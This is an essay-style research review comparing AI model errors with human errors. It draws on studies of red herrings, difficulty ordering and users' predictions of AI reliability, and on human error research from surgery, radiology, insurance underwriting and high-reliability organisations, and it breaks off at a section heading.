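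Easy questions can also be risky if a small addition makes a model miss one it would otherwise have answered correctly. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without a red herring, a short passage that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. Across 45,402 scored responses, the red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it.

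Each model separately rated the difficulty of the original problems without solving them. On the quarter of problems that models rated easiest, the red herring reduced accuracy by 17.6 points, from 66.6% to 49.0%. On the quarter rated hardest, it reduced accuracy by 6.1 points, from 38.1% to 32.0%. Some of this difference arises because a model that never solves a problem can't do any worse on it. When Akimitsu left out the problems that a model solved less than half the time, the trend was about half as strong and no longer clearly different from zero.

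No people took the exam, and the model itself rated which problems were easy. The experiment therefore can't show whether economists would have ignored the same passage, or whether the passage did the most damage on problems that economists find easy. It does show that a model's good record on plainly worded problems can overstate how well it will do when a client's email includes an irrelevant paragraph.

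### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. In the Dutch puzzles, common words were easier to find for both people and models, which makes their difficulty rankings more similar. In the Spelling Bee, words must be found from their letters, with no clue to their meaning, and knowing a word well seems to help a model less. When models mark schoolwork, the difficulties that people and models face may have little in common.

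The strength of the model also matters, though stronger models resembled people more in some studies and less in others. Amouyal and colleagues found that larger models resembled people more. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that weaker models' errors were easier for a classifier to tell from human ones. Weaker models, and those that spent less computation on reasoning, tended to infer rules that were too simple. In Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment, by contrast, the strongest models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 87%, compared with 71% for people, so they avoided many of the errors that people made.

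These results are consistent with each other if a model's errors tend to be most like people's when it is about as good as people at the task. A very weak model makes errors that nobody else makes. As it improves, it first stops making those errors, then starts to avoid the ones people make too. The limit on κ when accuracies differ also produces this rise and fall in measured similarity. A strong model can still share the human difficulty ordering, as GPT-5.6 Sol does on the Dutch puzzles, because its few errors can be mostly on the hardest items.

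A model can also perform more like people without making the same mistakes. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which people and models had to repeat a string of digits. Two prompting methods brought the models' overall memory span closer to the human one. With one method, however, 87% of the models' wrong strings had the right length, compared with 55% for people. The models typically repeated the whole sequence with one or two wrong digits in the middle. With the other method, they often cut the sequence short.

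The same experiment is also relevant to Schneier and Sanders's claim that human errors cluster and model errors don't. After one error, people made another 71% of the time. Models did so 56% of the time with the first method and 94% with the second. So whether model errors clustered more or less than human errors depended on how the researchers set up the model.

Similar errors may also have different causes. Participants in the study of misleading sentences saw the words one at a time, for less than half a second each, while the models had the whole text available. Time pressure could therefore explain some of the human errors but none of the models'. Studdiford and Lupyan looked for causes directly by altering the activity of individual units inside a model. Units that responded to specific content, such as soup or a painting, contributed more to the model's human-like answers than units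 that tracked the abstract structure of a problem. Studdiford and Lupyan take this as a sign that people also reason by matching patterns, but nobody can run the equivalent experiment on people, so their claim about human reasoning is still inferred from behaviour.

### Do models signal their own errors?

Schneier and Sanders also claimed that models, unlike people, give no sign when a question is beyond them. The Dutch puzzles showed this difference clearly. One participant got 79 answers wrong by the answer key, and 47 of those were blanks, left because the person had no answer they considered good enough. GPT-5.6 Sol got 28 wrong. Seven of those were blanks, but only because the model ran out of room for its reasoning before it settled on a word. The prompt asked for a single word and did not offer the option of passing, so this shows the model's default behavior. It might have passed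 more often if invited to.

A model's written explanation gives little warning of an error either. When Akimitsu asked models to explain their answers, the red herring lowered accuracy from 62% to 49%, but the final answer still followed from the stated reasoning in about 85% of cases, almost the same as without it. A reader who checked only whether the answer followed from the reasoning would have missed most of the drop in accuracy. Asking again would have helped little, since the models' answers were about as stable over five attempts with the red herring as without it.

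The difficulty ratings in that experiment partly predicted accuracy. On the original problems, accuracy was about 67% in each of the two quarters that models rated easiest, 59% in the next and 38% in the quarter rated hardest. A high rating was therefore a useful warning, but a low rating did not distinguish safe problems from average ones. The models also rated the versions with a red herring as slightly easier, although that difference could be due to chance.

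Li and colleagues drew the harsher conclusion that models can't predict their own limitations. They checked whether models had given higher difficulty ratings to the exam questions that they themselves got wrong. Their measure was the probability that a question the model missed had a higher rating than one it got right. Chance would give 0.5, and the models scored close to that. But the test was indirect, because the models had rated how hard each question would be for students, with the correct answer in front of them, rather than how likely they were to get it right themselves.

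Neither experiment asked a model to rate its confidence in a particular answer, so neither tested calibration, which means that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that models don't give warnings unprompted than that they have no basis for giving them.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports evidence that a language model's internal activity, before it begins to answer, contains signals of whether it will succeed or fail. These signals were harder to read when a model reasoned at length, which is also when it performed best. In the same models, the internal activity continued to reflect how hard people find a problem, even after human difficulty had stopped predicting whether the model would fail.

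As models reasoned more, the length of their written reasoning increasingly tracked how hard people find a question instead of how likely the model was to get it wrong. A user may take a long chain of reasoning as a sign of difficulty and check that answer more carefully than a short one. But the long answer may well be to a question that is hard for people and not for the model, while a short answer to an easy-looking question goes unchecked.

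## Why might human-like errors make a system easier to rely on?

The main argument for human-like errors is that they would help users guess more accurately where a system will fail. Users make such a guess when they check the answers to questions that look hard and accept the rest.

Users of a general-purpose system decide which tasks to give it. They can't test it on every task beforehand, so they try a few and generalize from the results, much as they would about a person. They expect that if it can do a hard task, it can also do the easier ones that usually go with it. If the system's abilities follow the human pattern, this expectation is right, and users give it fewer tasks that it will fail. Otherwise, they give it easy tasks that it can't do and may withhold hard ones that it can.

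Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) give a recent version of this argument in *Cognitive Dark Matter*. They asked three leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, to build a web page for practising chess endgames in which one move gives checkmate. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code, including a board with draggable pieces, but they often supplied impossible positions. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. A novice programmer might have struggled to make the pieces draggable but would have checked that the page offered endgames to practise.

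Mineault and colleagues conclude that people intuitively misjudge, and badly, how AI performance carries over between tasks. The researchers expect systems built on human-like mental processes to fail in ways that people can anticipate and correct. The chess page illustrates this view but doesn't test it, and the researchers accept that later models may not make the same mistake.

### Do people judge AI systems as they judge people?

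The argument depends on how people generalize. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, but its success on a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it.

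One group of participants predicted how a randomly chosen person would do on a problem, and another group predicted how ChatGPT would do. Both groups expected less success on problems that people find harder, but the decline was about half as steep for ChatGPT (a slope of −0.32, compared with −0.65). Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when they saw it fail an easy problem than a hard one. Judging a pupil this way would be sensible, but it was misleading for ChatGPT on these problems.

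In a second experiment, 117 participants chose between a person and an AI system for two kinds of problem. People got 78% right on the kind they found easy and 23% on the kind they found hard, while the AI got 66% on both. After 60 rounds of choosing and seeing the result, each participant decided who would do ten more problems of each kind. The best plan was to give the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI, which would yield an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 if the AI did them all.

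When the AI had a name and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them, 34% of participants delegated everything to it, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box". The misjudgment lost participants only about one answer in twenty in this case, and changing the presentation reduced it without changing the system's errors.

Other studies find that people expect AI to be more like a person than it is. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o in a set of decision problems. Their average predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI system's abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they don't. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives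 the example of a model that can define "metaphor" but is poor at telling whether a text contains one.

### Arithmetic and calculus

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) develops a framework for measuring the harm such expectations cause. Its central idea is the human generalization function, which describes how people who see a system answer one question revise their beliefs about how it will answer another.

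An ordinary test fixes its questions in advance. If p(x) is the share of question x in the test, and t(x) is 1 when the model answers x correctly and 0 when it doesn't, then

accuracy on fixed questions = Σ p(x) · t(x)

In everyday use, people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they believe about the model, f. If h(x | f) is the share of question x among those that people give to that model, then

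accuracy on chosen questions = Σ h(x | f) · t(x)

A model that can answer more questions may do better by the first formula and worse by the second. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model 1 can do nothing else. Model 2 can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user who has tried both models gives Model 1 only arithmetic but concludes that Model 2 is good at mathematics in general and gives it all three subjects. With 100 questions in each subject, the results are:

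| | Arithmetic | Single-variable calculus | Multivariable calculus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 100 right | not asked | not asked | 100 right, 0 wrong |
| Model 2 | 100 right | 100 wrong | 100 right | 200 right, 100 wrong |

Suppose a right answer gains the user one point and a wrong answer loses c points. Model 1 then earns 100 points and Model 2 earns 200 − 100c. The two scores are equal when c is 1. When c is higher, Model 1 is the better choice, even though Model 2 can answer everything Model 1 can and more. If c is 3, using Model 2 leaves the user 100 points worse off than using no model.

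Now suppose that a Model 3 can do arithmetic and single-variable calculus but not multivariable calculus. It can answer 200 of the 300 questions, as many as Model 2. But a user who sees it fail at multivariable calculus and then succeed at something easier will give it only the two subjects it can do, and will get 200 right answers and no wrong ones. When tasks have the same order of difficulty for a system as for people, its user only has to find the hardest level it can manage and can then expect it to handle everything easier. This benefit doesn't require the system to give the same wrong answers as people or to make mistakes for the same reasons.

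Vafa and colleagues also prove that if one model correctly answers every question that another does, and neither is perfect or useless, some pattern of use will always make the better model score worse. In the proof, hypothetical users ask the better model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it can answer. This shows that the reversal is possible, but measuring how often it happens requires data on real users.

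### What people expected of eight models

To find out how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate.

Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change people's beliefs, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were more likely to. The changes followed a pattern that a program could learn. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, it identified the one that did about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

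They then used BERT to estimate what people would believe about eight language models, and compared those beliefs with how the models actually did. For each question, y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and b is the estimated belief, between 0 and 1, that it would be right:

score = y · b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and α sets how much the wrong ones count. The researchers averaged it over many pairs of questions and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. Each α corresponds to a level of caution. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one costs α, handing over a question pays only when b is above α/(1 + α). That threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The scores for four of the eight models were:

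| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best at the 50% and 90% thresholds but worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence, which matters most when mistakes have serious consequences. In one of their examples, Llama-2 (70B) worked out an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic sum wrong. People who saw the first answer had become more confident that it would get the second right.

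The evidence for a reversal is thin, however. At the 99% threshold, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, and a gap that small, estimated from 500 pairs of questions, could be partly due to chance. With α at 99, the score is almost entirely the average doubt about questions the model got wrong. A score just under 0.4 means that people, as BERT estimated them, gave those questions roughly a 60% chance of a right answer, whichever model was answering. People therefore misplaced their confidence in small and large models alike. A user who insisted on 99% confidence would not hand over a question with a perceived 60% chance of a right answer, so the score measures false confidence rather than the harm from acting on it.

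The beliefs were also estimates about a model that people couldn't identify and hadn't used. Regular users of GPT-4 might have judged it more accurately.

A smaller part of the study compares predictions about models with predictions about people. Participants judged answers to school chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether a person or a language model had given them, and their predictions were more accurate for people. This is the most direct support for the idea that people find human patterns of error easier to predict. But it covers only 585 pairs of questions on two tasks, so it doesn't establish how predictable human errors are in general.

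There appears to be no published replication with newer models, and one might give different results. On the Dutch word puzzles, for example, people who assumed that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve the easy ones would rarely have been wrong.

### Calculators and small circles

In the calculus example, a warning label would fix the problem with Model 2. A user who knew that it couldn't do single-variable calculus would use it only for the other two subjects and get 200 right answers and no wrong ones, the same result as with Model 3. Users need to know where a system fails, and its resemblance to people is only one way to tell.

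In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) distinguish between alignment and clarity. Alignment means that a system's limits lie where the user expected them before trying it. Clarity is how certain the user is about where the limits lie. They proposed the distinction after an experiment in which errors on easy tasks did not reduce people's use of a system significantly more than errors on hard tasks did. Alignment makes clarity easier to reach, because the user then needs only a few observations. But a user can also gain clarity through long experience, or because the limits are easy to notice.

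A system does not have to be like a person to have alignment or clarity. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a calculator, whose abilities are unlike a person's but match what its users expect.

But a user can be certain about a system's limits and still be wrong about them. The user who gave Model 2 all three subjects may have had no doubts. Trust is warranted only if the user's picture of the system is accurate as well as clear. An accurate picture is easier to form with a calculator, because its keys hardly let anyone ask for something it can't do, whereas a chatbot accepts almost any request, including those it will get wrong.

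Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, studied what makes a system's limits easy to learn. They call the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. They expected people to learn this boundary more easily if it was simple, meaning that a few features could describe it, and if it was clean, meaning that the system always failed on one side and never on the other.

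They tested this with a game in which an AI system called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Participants earned 4 cents if they accepted Marvin's advice and it was right, and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could also press a button to get the correct answer, which earned nothing. Accepting the advice made money on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The game decided at random what counted as defective, so participants could not judge the objects for themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

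In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One participant learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and after about 45 rounds worked out that colour made no difference. A human inspector would be unlikely to fail on exactly the small circles, but participants could still learn the pattern because it was simple. They did worse when Marvin's errors followed two rules instead of one, or when the objects had more features.

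Participants also did worse when Marvin's errors followed the rule less closely. If Marvin failed on most of the cases covered by the rule and never on others, their decisions still improved with practice. If it failed on 85% of the cases covered by the rule and 15% of the rest, the share of good decisions stayed near 50%. The payoffs may partly explain this. With the 15% error rate, accepting Marvin's advice on the safer cases earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when Marvin made no errors on them, so participants had much less reason to accept it. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of participants to remove careless ones, which may make the error boundaries look easier to learn than they were.

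### Too many limits to learn

Defenders of human-like errors can reply that Marvin and calculators are too simple to represent today's systems. Marvin did one job, on objects with a few visible features. People use the same chatbot to summarise contracts, plan meals and write code, and they can't learn a separate rule, like the one about small circles, for every kind of request.

The economist Joshua Gans supports part of this reply with a mathematical model. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats tasks as points along a line. An AI system knows the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. If it knows the answers at a and b but at no point between them, its expected squared error on a task x in the gap is

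(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points on either end of a gap and largest in the middle, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. A user who can't see the known points doesn't know whether a task lies next to one or in the middle of a wide gap.

Gans compares the system to a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. Short spans are safe and long ones are dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across covers 80% of the distance on long spans, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres. Users therefore meet a system's weak areas more often than a simple average over the gaps suggests. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the longer ones still make up 80% of the distance. In the same way, a better system makes smaller errors but remains just as uneven.

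Users can learn from experience where a system is reliable. Gans shows that this learning is slow when tasks differ in many ways, or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. Both are true of language models. What users learn can also go out of date. Bansal and colleagues describe earlier work in which a more accurate update to a system could make people perform worse with it, because the new version made errors on cases where they had learned to trust the old one.

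Human-like errors would help most when a system is new to its users or has just been updated. If tasks that are harder for people were also harder for the system, users would have a rough idea of its limits before they first tried it. That knowledge would still apply after an update, as long as the new version kept the same ordering of difficulty.

But Gans's purely theoretical model also points to a remedy that doesn't depend on where the errors fall. If users could see how reliable the system was on the task in front of them, they could keep to the short spans and benefit even from a system too risky to use blindly. A language model could show them this by attaching an accurate warning to each doubtful answer. This would be a human-like trait, since people give such warnings too, but the errors themselves could still fall where people rarely make them. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration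 with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) suggests that developers test a system and tell users how it performs on particular groups of cases. This is easier for a tool that screens for one disease than for a chatbot.

The argument from predictability also requires a close match between the system's errors and human ones, because users who expect the system to do well on tasks people find easy will stop checking those tasks. If it fails one easy task in a hundred, leaving them unchecked is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than 99 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That error rate is probably acceptable for restaurant recommendations but may not be for drug doses. Experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that a human name and manner strengthen users' expectation that the system will find the same tasks easy as people do, whether or not it does. A system that talks like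 a person but fails on different tasks may therefore be harder to rely on safely than one that is openly a machine.

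## How regular are human errors themselves?

Users who expect an AI system to fail like a person need to know how people fail. Schneier and Sanders think most of us do know, because life experience makes it fairly easy to guess when and where people will make mistakes. Accident researchers agree that human errors follow patterns, but there are several patterns, with different causes, and some surprise even people who know the work well.

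### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The psychologist James Reason classified human failures by how they come about. He argued in *Understanding adverse events* (1995) that different types of error have different mechanisms and call for different ways of managing the risk. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses much the same classification and illustrates it with real accidents in *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999).

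A slip is an action that doesn't go as planned. For example, a chemist calculating the quantities for two reactions swapped the figures. One reaction ran with only 70% of the ingredient that kept it under control, and the resulting explosion destroyed the plant. The company had no system for checking such calculations and had not designed the plant to cope with a runaway reaction.

A lapse is a failure of memory. A tanker driver had almost finished filling his vehicle with flammable liquid when a telephone rang. He ignored it for about five minutes, then closed the valves and went to answer it. When he came back, he drove away with the hose still attached. A half-completed checklist in plain view might have reminded him. A device that stopped the tanker from moving while the hose was attached would have prevented this even if he had ignored the checklist.

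In this classification, people make a mistake when they do the wrong thing believing it to be right. One operator knew that a tank took about 30 minutes to fill, so he ignored its alarms when they went off early. Nobody had told him that the pipe into the tank was now wider, and the tank overflowed. Better communication would have prevented this. Reason, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, writes that mistakes can also go unnoticed for a long time because it isn't always obvious what the right plan would have been.

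Finally, a violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually to get the job done. A steel erector fell 20 metres to his death on a site that provided harnesses but nowhere to attach them. An attachment point might have helped him, but another rule about harnesses would not have. In a study of Dutch railways, 95% of the workforce thought they could not finish on time if they followed all the rules.

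Managers need to know which type of error they are dealing with. Training is the key to avoiding mistakes, according to HSE, but it can't eliminate slips and lapses, which happen in tasks people know so well that they hardly think about them.

This is a problem for Schneier and Sanders, who expect people to make errors at the edge of their knowledge. The tanker driver knew he had to disconnect the hose. Schneier and Sanders also expect people to admit ignorance, but the operator was confident enough to overrule an alarm. It is therefore ordinary for people to fail at something easy, to be confidently wrong, and to make errors when a puzzle about soup changes by a word or two. Chatbots may still do these things more often, or in stranger situations.

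HSE calls human failure "normal and predictable". Reason (2000) partly agrees in *Human error*, observing that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors whoever is involved. He adds that the specific forms of front-line errors are often hard to foresee, but an organisation can find and correct the conditions behind them, such as fatigue or badly designed equipment. A manager may know that interruptions make drivers forget steps, but not which driver will forget which step.

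### Radiologists and surgeons

Competent people sometimes make errors that look absurd afterwards. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 experienced radiologists to search five lung scans, each with 100 to 500 images, for nodules, which are small growths that can be a sign of cancer. In the last scan, the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, which faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*.

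A hospital that guarded only against errors its staff could imagine would have been unprepared for this one. Psychologists had less reason to be surprised, because they already knew of inattentional blindness, in which people miss something obvious because they are attending to something else. In a famous earlier experiment, many people counting passes in a basketball game failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through it.

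*The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that none of the novices who took the same test saw the gorilla either, so the radiologists were not simply careless. We can't estimate from this experiment how often radiologists miss something dangerous, because it tested only 24 of them with one odd, harmless object. But *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes other experiments with objects that do matter to patients, such as a large breast mass. It also notes that radiologists who have found one abnormality can be less likely to notice another, though an onlooker might easily have guessed that finding one would make a doctor more alert.

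Surgeons sometimes operate on the wrong part of the body, which hospitals try to prevent by marking limbs. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025) lists 127 reports of wrong surgery from American healthcare organisations. Of these, 86 were at the wrong site, including 48 on the wrong side of the body. The organisations also reported 119 objects left inside patients, 40 of them sponges, although counting sponges and instruments is a standard precaution.

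Reporting is voluntary, so these figures are not rates. *A standardized marking procedure for ENT operations to prevent wrong-site surgery* cites published estimates of 0.09 to 4.5 wrong-site surgeries per 10,000 procedures, a fiftyfold range.

Even a low rate adds up over a career. In a survey of American neurosurgeons, 25% of the 138 who responded said that they had at some point cut into the wrong side of a patient's head, as *The 5th anniversary of the "Universal Protocol"* recounts. If the chance of such an error is p in every operation, the chance of making at least one in n operations is

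P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A surgeon who performs 10,000 operations has about a 9% chance of making the error at least once at the lowest published rate, and a 99% chance at the highest. A 25% chance corresponds to only 0.29 errors per 10,000 operations. The neurosurgeons who answered may not be typical, but their answers are compatible with an error that is very rare in any single operation but that many competent surgeons make at least once.

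### Experts who disagree

Experts also differ from one another on the same case. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a test in which an insurance company's underwriters, who set the prices of policies, independently priced the same cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the average of the two prices, so if one underwriter asked for $7,250, another might ask for $12,750.

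In a 1981 study, 208 American federal judges considered the same 16 hypothetical cases. Only three cases produced a unanimous decision on whether to send the offender to prison. The study predates the federal guidelines that limited judges' discretion, so it is poor evidence of how sentencing works today.

People don't always agree with themselves either. When experienced software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, their estimates differed by 71% on average.

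Judges can disagree without either being wrong, because there may be no single correct sentence for a crime. But two very different prices for the same risk can't both be accurate. The variation also makes it less clear what counts as a human-like error. If two underwriters differ by half, a program whose prices match one of them will look wrong to the other. The same problem arises when people identify pictures, because different people's errors overlap well above chance but far from completely.

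The executives' guess is a problem for anyone who relies on life experience to judge how regular human errors are. They had worked with underwriters for years and still underestimated the disagreement among them by a factor of five. Each underwriter's price probably looked reasonable on its own, and the company discovered the spread only when several people priced the same case.

### How organisations make people reliable

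Schneier and Sanders write that societies have built systems for dealing with human mistakes over millennia. Surgeons have always been able to confuse left and right, but the standard American safeguard against wrong-site surgery, the Universal Protocol, took effect only in July 2004. Orthopaedic surgeons were among the first to campaign against the error, in 1997, and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, held a summit on it in May 2003 before introducing the protocol. *Pathologist performed fine needle aspirations & implementation of JCAHO Universal Protocol* describes the protocol as a response to errors that kept happening.

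Under the protocol, staff mark the site and then take a "time-out" before the operation to confirm the patient and the plan. These steps catch some errors, but they also depend on people. Over 30 months from 2004 to 2006, Pennsylvania hospitals reported 427 wrong-site events, 56% of them near misses. In 31 cases, a formal time-out failed to prevent the error. In the Joint Commission's figures for 2024, missing or incomplete time-outs made up 10% of the contributing factors in wrong surgeries, and failure to follow policies made up another 12%.

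Reason compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, which open, close and move about, and an accident happens when the holes in many slices line up. In 1987, the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left port with its bow doors open and sank, killing 189 people by HSE's count. Closing the doors was a simple task, but the crew failed to do it and no other defence caught the error. The company had no effective system for reporting whether the doors were closed, and commercial pressure had kept it from learning earlier lessons.

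Other organisations do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations, and the usual examples are air traffic control centres, nuclear power plants and the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers. Their staff are as fallible as anyone else. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarises what the research found them to have in common:

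- They are preoccupied with failure. They study near misses, and treat a period without failures as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough.
- They are reluctant to accept simple explanations, and bring in people with different training to question them.
- A small group always keeps a detailed picture of what is going on.
- Teams practise coping with surprises.
- Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, and decisions go to whoever has the relevant expertise.

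Several of these habits use differences among people that an ordinary manager might try to remove. Reason notes that high-reliability organisations treat people's ability to adapt to changing events as one of their most important safeguards. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) similarly argues that human operators give a complex system flexibility without making it less reliable.

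Researchers chose these organisations because they had good records, so the evidence for the five traits can't show how many organisations with the same traits had disasters anyway. Dietterich presents the research partly as an answer to Charles Perrow, a sociologist who argued in 1984 that accidents are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems, but a run of good years at a few organisations can't refute that argument.

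Dietterich concludes that people and the AI system they use must together form a high-reliability organisation, and that nobody should deploy AI in high-risk work where this is impossible. He compares two uses of face recognition. At 15 public events, a system used by the police in South Wales correctly picked out 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, but it also raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alerts were wrong. Dietterich thinks the police could manage these errors if staff checked every alert and looked for patterns in the false ones. An officer with a body camera, facing someone who might be armed, could not manage the same errors, and they might be fatal. In both settings, it makes little difference whether a human would have confused the same two faces.

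He does want AI systems whose behaviour their human teammates can predict, and which can identify the limits of their own expertise. Neither property requires human-like errors. ITU's *Can AI be made trustworthy?* summarises a later talk in which he gave the AI systems of the time an A for situational awareness and a B for detecting anomalies, but failing grades for explaining anomalies and for improvising.

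### Is it familiarity or likeness that helps?

A defender of human-like errors can accept all of this and still argue that human errors fall within a known range. For example, a surgeon may operate on the wrong leg but will not forget what a leg is. Schneier and Sanders write that people sometimes make incomprehensible mistakes, but that this is rare and often a sign of a more serious problem, and that we tend not to put such people in decision-making positions. They cite no evidence for this, and one reader of Schneier's blog questioned whether we really keep such people out of those positions.

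The reply is strongest when applied to qualifications. A medical exam doesn't test whether candidates know what a leg is, because its designers can assume that people know this, but they can't assume the same of an AI system that passes the exam.

But keeping odd people out of critical jobs doesn't prevent serious errors. Reason observes that the best people often make the worst mistakes. If a quarter of neurosurgeons have cut into the wrong side of a head, a hospital can't solve the problem by dismissing everyone who has done it. Familiar kinds of error have also ruined a chemical plant and sunk a ferry, so an error isn't acceptable merely because we recognise it as human.

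An error's familiarity and its likeness to human errors are also separate advantages, although they usually come together. The radiologists who failed to see the gorilla made a very human error, but most people were not familiar with it. The insurance executives misjudged colleagues they knew well. In both cases, people learned about a human pattern of error from an experiment, much as engineers learn about a machine's errors.

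Pumps, valves and calculators can be familiar to us even though they don't fail the way people do. HSE urges companies to manage human failure as rigorously as the technical side of safety, which suggests that many already controlled machine failures better than human ones.

Some safeguards work even when the cause of an error is unfamiliar. The device that holds a tanker in place would hold it whether a distracted person or a faulty program was driving. A plant that could contain a runaway reaction would contain it whether a person or a program got the calculation wrong. But reminders and rest breaks work only on something that forgets or gets tired.

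Familiarity with a system's errors therefore matters more than their resemblance to human errors, which helps mainly by making a new system's errors familiar from the start. This advantage matters because human errors change slowly, whereas an AI model's errors can change with each update. The surgeons who operated on the wrong side in 2024 made the kind of error that the Universal Protocol was written to prevent twenty years earlier, so hospitals could keep learning from the same reports.

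## Do people trust a system more when it errs as a person would?

David Cox expected people to forgive a machine for mistakes they could have made themselves. Experiments can test that prediction, but the result won't show whether the trust is deserved. People may give up on a machine after a strange mistake even though it is the better option, or keep using it after an ordinary mistake that should have warned them.

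Early experiments gave the prediction some support. Participants looked for targets with the help of an automated aid that sometimes missed easy targets for one group and difficult ones for another. Participants who saw it miss easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on difficult ones, and they did worse overall. Their distrust would be sensible with a human colleague, since someone who misses a target in plain view will probably miss a hidden one too. But in the first experiment, the aid that missed easy targets did not miss difficult ones, so participants were overruling it on the targets it detected most reliably.

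### Ordinary mistakes by a statistical model

People can also lose confidence in a machine when it makes ordinary mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose between forecasts by a human and by a statistical model. In the first, 361 participants played a business school's admissions officer. They read about real past applicants and predicted how well each later did, as a percentile among classmates.

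One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they were. A second group saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants and how far off those were. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more applicants, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

The model was the better forecaster in all five studies, but people who had seen its forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. In the first study, they rated their confidence in it at about 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.1 among those who hadn't. Seeing their own errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. People who had seen the model's forecasts were also less likely to choose it when ranking American states by number of airline passengers, a task on which they made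 nearly twice as much error as the model. The same was true when the alternative was another person's forecasts, although in that study seeing the person's errors lowered confidence in the person too.

Some loss of confidence was reasonable, since the model's forecasts were off by 23 percentiles on average and participants may have expected better. But participants' own forecasts were off by 27, so switching to them made their predictions less accurate. Even people who were equally confident in the model and the human mostly chose the human.

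The model's errors were ordinary. It placed the same applicants on the same scale as the participants and missed by a similar distance. Dietvorst and colleagues didn't test whether it misjudged the same applicants as the participants did, so its errors may have been unlike human ones in that respect. Still, participants reacted differently to an ordinary misjudgment when a machine made it. Trust in a machine may also be hard to restore, because failures affect trust more than correct recommendations do, as Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found with an aid for diagnosing faults in a technical system.

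### Jackets and laptops

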